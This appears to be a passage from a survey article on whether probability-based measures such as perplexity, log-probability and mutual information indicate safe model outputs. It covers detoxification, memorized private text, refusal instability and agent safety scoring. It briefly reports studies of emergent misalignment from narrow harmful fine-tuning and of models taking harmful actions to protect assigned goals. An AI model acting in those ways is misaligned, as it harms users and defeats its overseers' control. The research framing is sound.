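Here P(a | q) is the probability of answer a after question q, and P(a) is its probability without the question. The measure is high when the question makes the answer much more probable. It is essentially the logarithm of Holtzman and colleagues' correction for uncommon wordings.

Suppose someone asks whether to pull up a friend who has fallen off a ladder and can't move his legs. With invented probabilities, the measure could work like this:

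| | "Yes." | "No. Keep him still and call an ambulance." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 2 | 10 |
| Log-probability after the question | −1.6 | −14 |
| Average per token | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Log-probability without the question | −4 | −38 |
| Mutual information | 2.4 | 24 |

Total and average log-probability are both higher for the dangerous answer, "Yes.", because it is short and common. Mutual information is higher for the safe answer, which would be improbable without the question. But a detailed harmful answer can also fit its question closely and score well. The model still samples answers from P(a | q), so most of them may be "Yes."

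Larger models did somewhat better on the pairs, partly because the test also measured general ability. A prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant improved the results further, especially for large models. It even improved harmlessness scores, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. But when the models wrote freely without this prompt, larger ones produced more toxic text. A model's ability to choose the better of two answers is therefore poor evidence that it will write safe ones.

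The results didn't carry over to a set of Finnish models. *FinGPT* (2023) used a translated version of the test, and its base models beat random guessing only in the "other" category. The differences between model sizes were not significant.

In *SafeText*, Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022) compared the perplexities of safe and dangerous advice. They collected dangerous advice, such as throwing water on a grease fire, from joke forums on Reddit, and paid people to write safe advice for the same 367 situations. GPT-2 gave the safe advice a lower average perplexity than the dangerous advice in only 44% of situations. Yet when GPT-2 completed prompts for these situations itself, only 1.5% of its 1,101 completions could have led to physical harm.

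These results can both be true because the two pieces of advice are a tiny part of what GPT-2 could write. Many of its completions contained no advice, such as a statement that people with headaches are not alone. The source of the advice may also have affected its perplexity. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which may have been closer in style to the forum posts than to the paid writers' text.

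A larger comparison found a slight difference in the other direction. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) used 6,541 sentences about 13 social groups, some benign (neutral or positive) and some harmful (subtly demeaning). The average log-perplexity under GPT-2 models was 3.45 for the benign sentences and 3.67 for the harmful ones, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in each group. If the values in each group are normally distributed, a random harmful sentence has higher perplexity than a random benign one only about 56% of the time.

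The paper's safety scores look much worse because they divide each sentence's perplexity by its toxicity rating. A harmful sentence rated 4 counts in the model's favour only if its perplexity is more than four times that of a benign sentence rated 1. The raw perplexities show more directly whether probable text is safe.

Researchers have recently used pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each pair, they measured the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The harmful training raised this margin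 for nearly every pair, so it shifted probability towards the misaligned answers.

The margin was still a poor predictor of what the models wrote. The table shows results for nine prompts, with 16 random samples each.

| Training data | Average margin | Misaligned samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | +0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The sports model had the lowest margin but not the lowest rate of misaligned answers. Small margins per token also add up over a whole answer. If both answers had 100 tokens, a margin of −0.022 would make the aligned text nine times as probable as the misaligned one. The model could still write misaligned answers 42% of the time, because it has many other ways to phrase both kinds of answer.

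A change in the margin can be misleading too. The margin can rise because the aligned answers have become less probable, which can happen for reasons unrelated to misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a similar measure but looks at the misaligned and aligned answers separately where it can.

Training a model on human preferences does not reliably make it give the better answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that models trained this way gave the preferred answer the higher probability in far fewer pairs than ideal training would achieve, even for pairs in their own training data.

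### Toxicity and perplexity

Researchers who try to make models less toxic usually also report perplexity, to check that the text is still fluent. Reducing toxicity often raises perplexity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes two existing methods, SASA and RAD, that have a setting to control this tradeoff. A higher value makes the output less toxic but raises its perplexity.

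Some of this increase is unavoidable if the original model computes the perplexity. Suppose that at five points in a 20-token reply to a hostile message, the model gives an insult a probability of 0.5 and a milder word 0.3. Choosing the milder word every time raises the reply's perplexity by about 14%, even if a reader would find it just as fluent.

Harmless repetition can score well on both measures, so *UniDetox* (2025) also reports how varied the wording is.

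A rise in perplexity is more worrying on ordinary human writing, because it means the model has become worse at predicting how some people write. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that detoxification raised perplexity more on African American English and on text that mentions minority groups than on other English. Johannes Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect the same year. Toxicity classifiers are a likely cause, because detoxification makes the text they label as toxic less probable. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that these classifiers overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

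The effects can also differ between languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) trained models to be less toxic using data in one language and tested them in others. For one model, average perplexity across seven languages was 35.0 before training. It rose to about 123 after training on Spanish data but fell to about 30 after training on Arabic data. The increase with Spanish was so large that something besides the removal of toxic language probably contributed. An average over languages or dialects can therefore hide serious damage to some of them.

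### Memorized private text

Low perplexity can be a sign of memorized text, but tracing predictable passages to the training data shows that the sign is uncertain. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used perplexity and related scores to rank text generated by GPT-2. About a third of the 1,800 passages they checked were copies of training text, and some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

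Such a passage may be fluent and accurate, but publishing it can still harm the person it describes. Selecting by likelihood could make these passages more common in the output. Like the repetitive loops in the earlier example, a memorized passage may be rare in single samples but likely to be chosen when a program picks the most predictable of many.

### Refusals across repeated samples

An aligned model may refuse a harmful request in one sample and comply in the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A model judge classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Over all 20 responses, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The table shows the percentage that received more than one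 label within a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, so the changes in the first row probably come from tiny numerical differences in the hardware and from the judge. For Qwen 2.5, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests whose five greedy responses were identical.

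Much of the variation occurred on requests whose harmfulness is debatable. For the Llama model, the labels were unstable for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Greedy decoding was more consistent, but it wasn't clearly safer. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests the models may have written less coherent responses at that temperature. A garbled answer to a dangerous question may be harmless, but a developer would be unlikely to want to make a model safe by making it less coherent.

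A safe greedy response can also hide unsafe alternatives. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, studied models that act through software tools. Their method searches the sequences of actions that a model might take, ignores those far less likely than a typical one, and computes:

safety score = total probability of safe sequences / total probability of all sequences considered

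The description of the experiments defines the score as the fraction of explored sequences that were safe. On tasks where all four models had acted safely under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B had an average score of only 0.88, so the search found unsafe behaviour that a single greedy run had missed. This doesn't necessarily mean a 12% risk in ordinary use, because the search deliberately explores unsafe branches and the definition doesn't mention the sequences' probabilities.

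A model's most common behaviour is safer than a random sample on some requests and less safe on others. A majority vote strengthens whichever behaviour is more common, as it does with right and wrong answers. If a model refuses a request 40% of the time, a majority vote over 25 responses will result in a refusal only about 15% of the time. Larsen recommends majority voting in high-stakes decisions, but it helps only on requests that the model already refuses more often than not.

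### How to test likelihood selection for safety

There does not seem to be a published experiment that picks the most probable of n responses to harmful requests and measures whether the result is safer. Existing evidence doesn't even settle which direction the effect would take. Consider two invented responses to a harmful request:

| | Stock refusal | Detailed harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
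| Tokens | 12 | 300 |
| Total log-probability | −6 | −60 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.22 |

As in the earlier mathematics example, total log-probability selects the short response, which here is the refusal, and perplexity selects the long, harmful one. If total log-probability always favoured refusals, a model that refuses a harmful request 30% of the time would refuse it more than 99% of the time when selecting from 16 samples. But this apparent gain in safety would make the model much less helpful, because a harmless request that it wrongly refuses 5% of the time would then get a refusal 56% of the time.

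A good test would therefore need harmless requests as well as harmful ones:

1. Collect clearly harmful requests, borderline ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.
2. Draw 64 responses to each from several base and aligned models, at more than one temperature.
3. From the first 4, 16 and 64 responses, select one by total log-probability, one by average log-probability and one at random. Add a greedy response for comparison.
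4. Have people, or judges from other model families, label the selected responses as harmful, a refusal, safe and useful, or broken, without knowing how the program selected them.

The labels must separate refusals from broken or evasive responses. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring the share of harmful responses both among all responses and among only those that clearly take the harmful action or refuse it. If 20 of 100 responses are harmful, 30 are refusals and 50 are neither, the two figures are 20% and 40%. If selection only excluded the 50 unclear responses, the rate of harmful responses would double, but the ratio of harmful responses to refusals would stay the same.

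The same paper compares estimates from sampled responses with the gap between the model's raw scores for the harmful action and for refusal. Computing those scores requires no sampling and no judge, so researchers could use them to check many more prompts. They would still need sampled responses, because many different texts can express the same action.

As with correctness, the analysis should compare responses to the same request, because models tend to refuse dangerous requests briefly and answer harmless ones at length.
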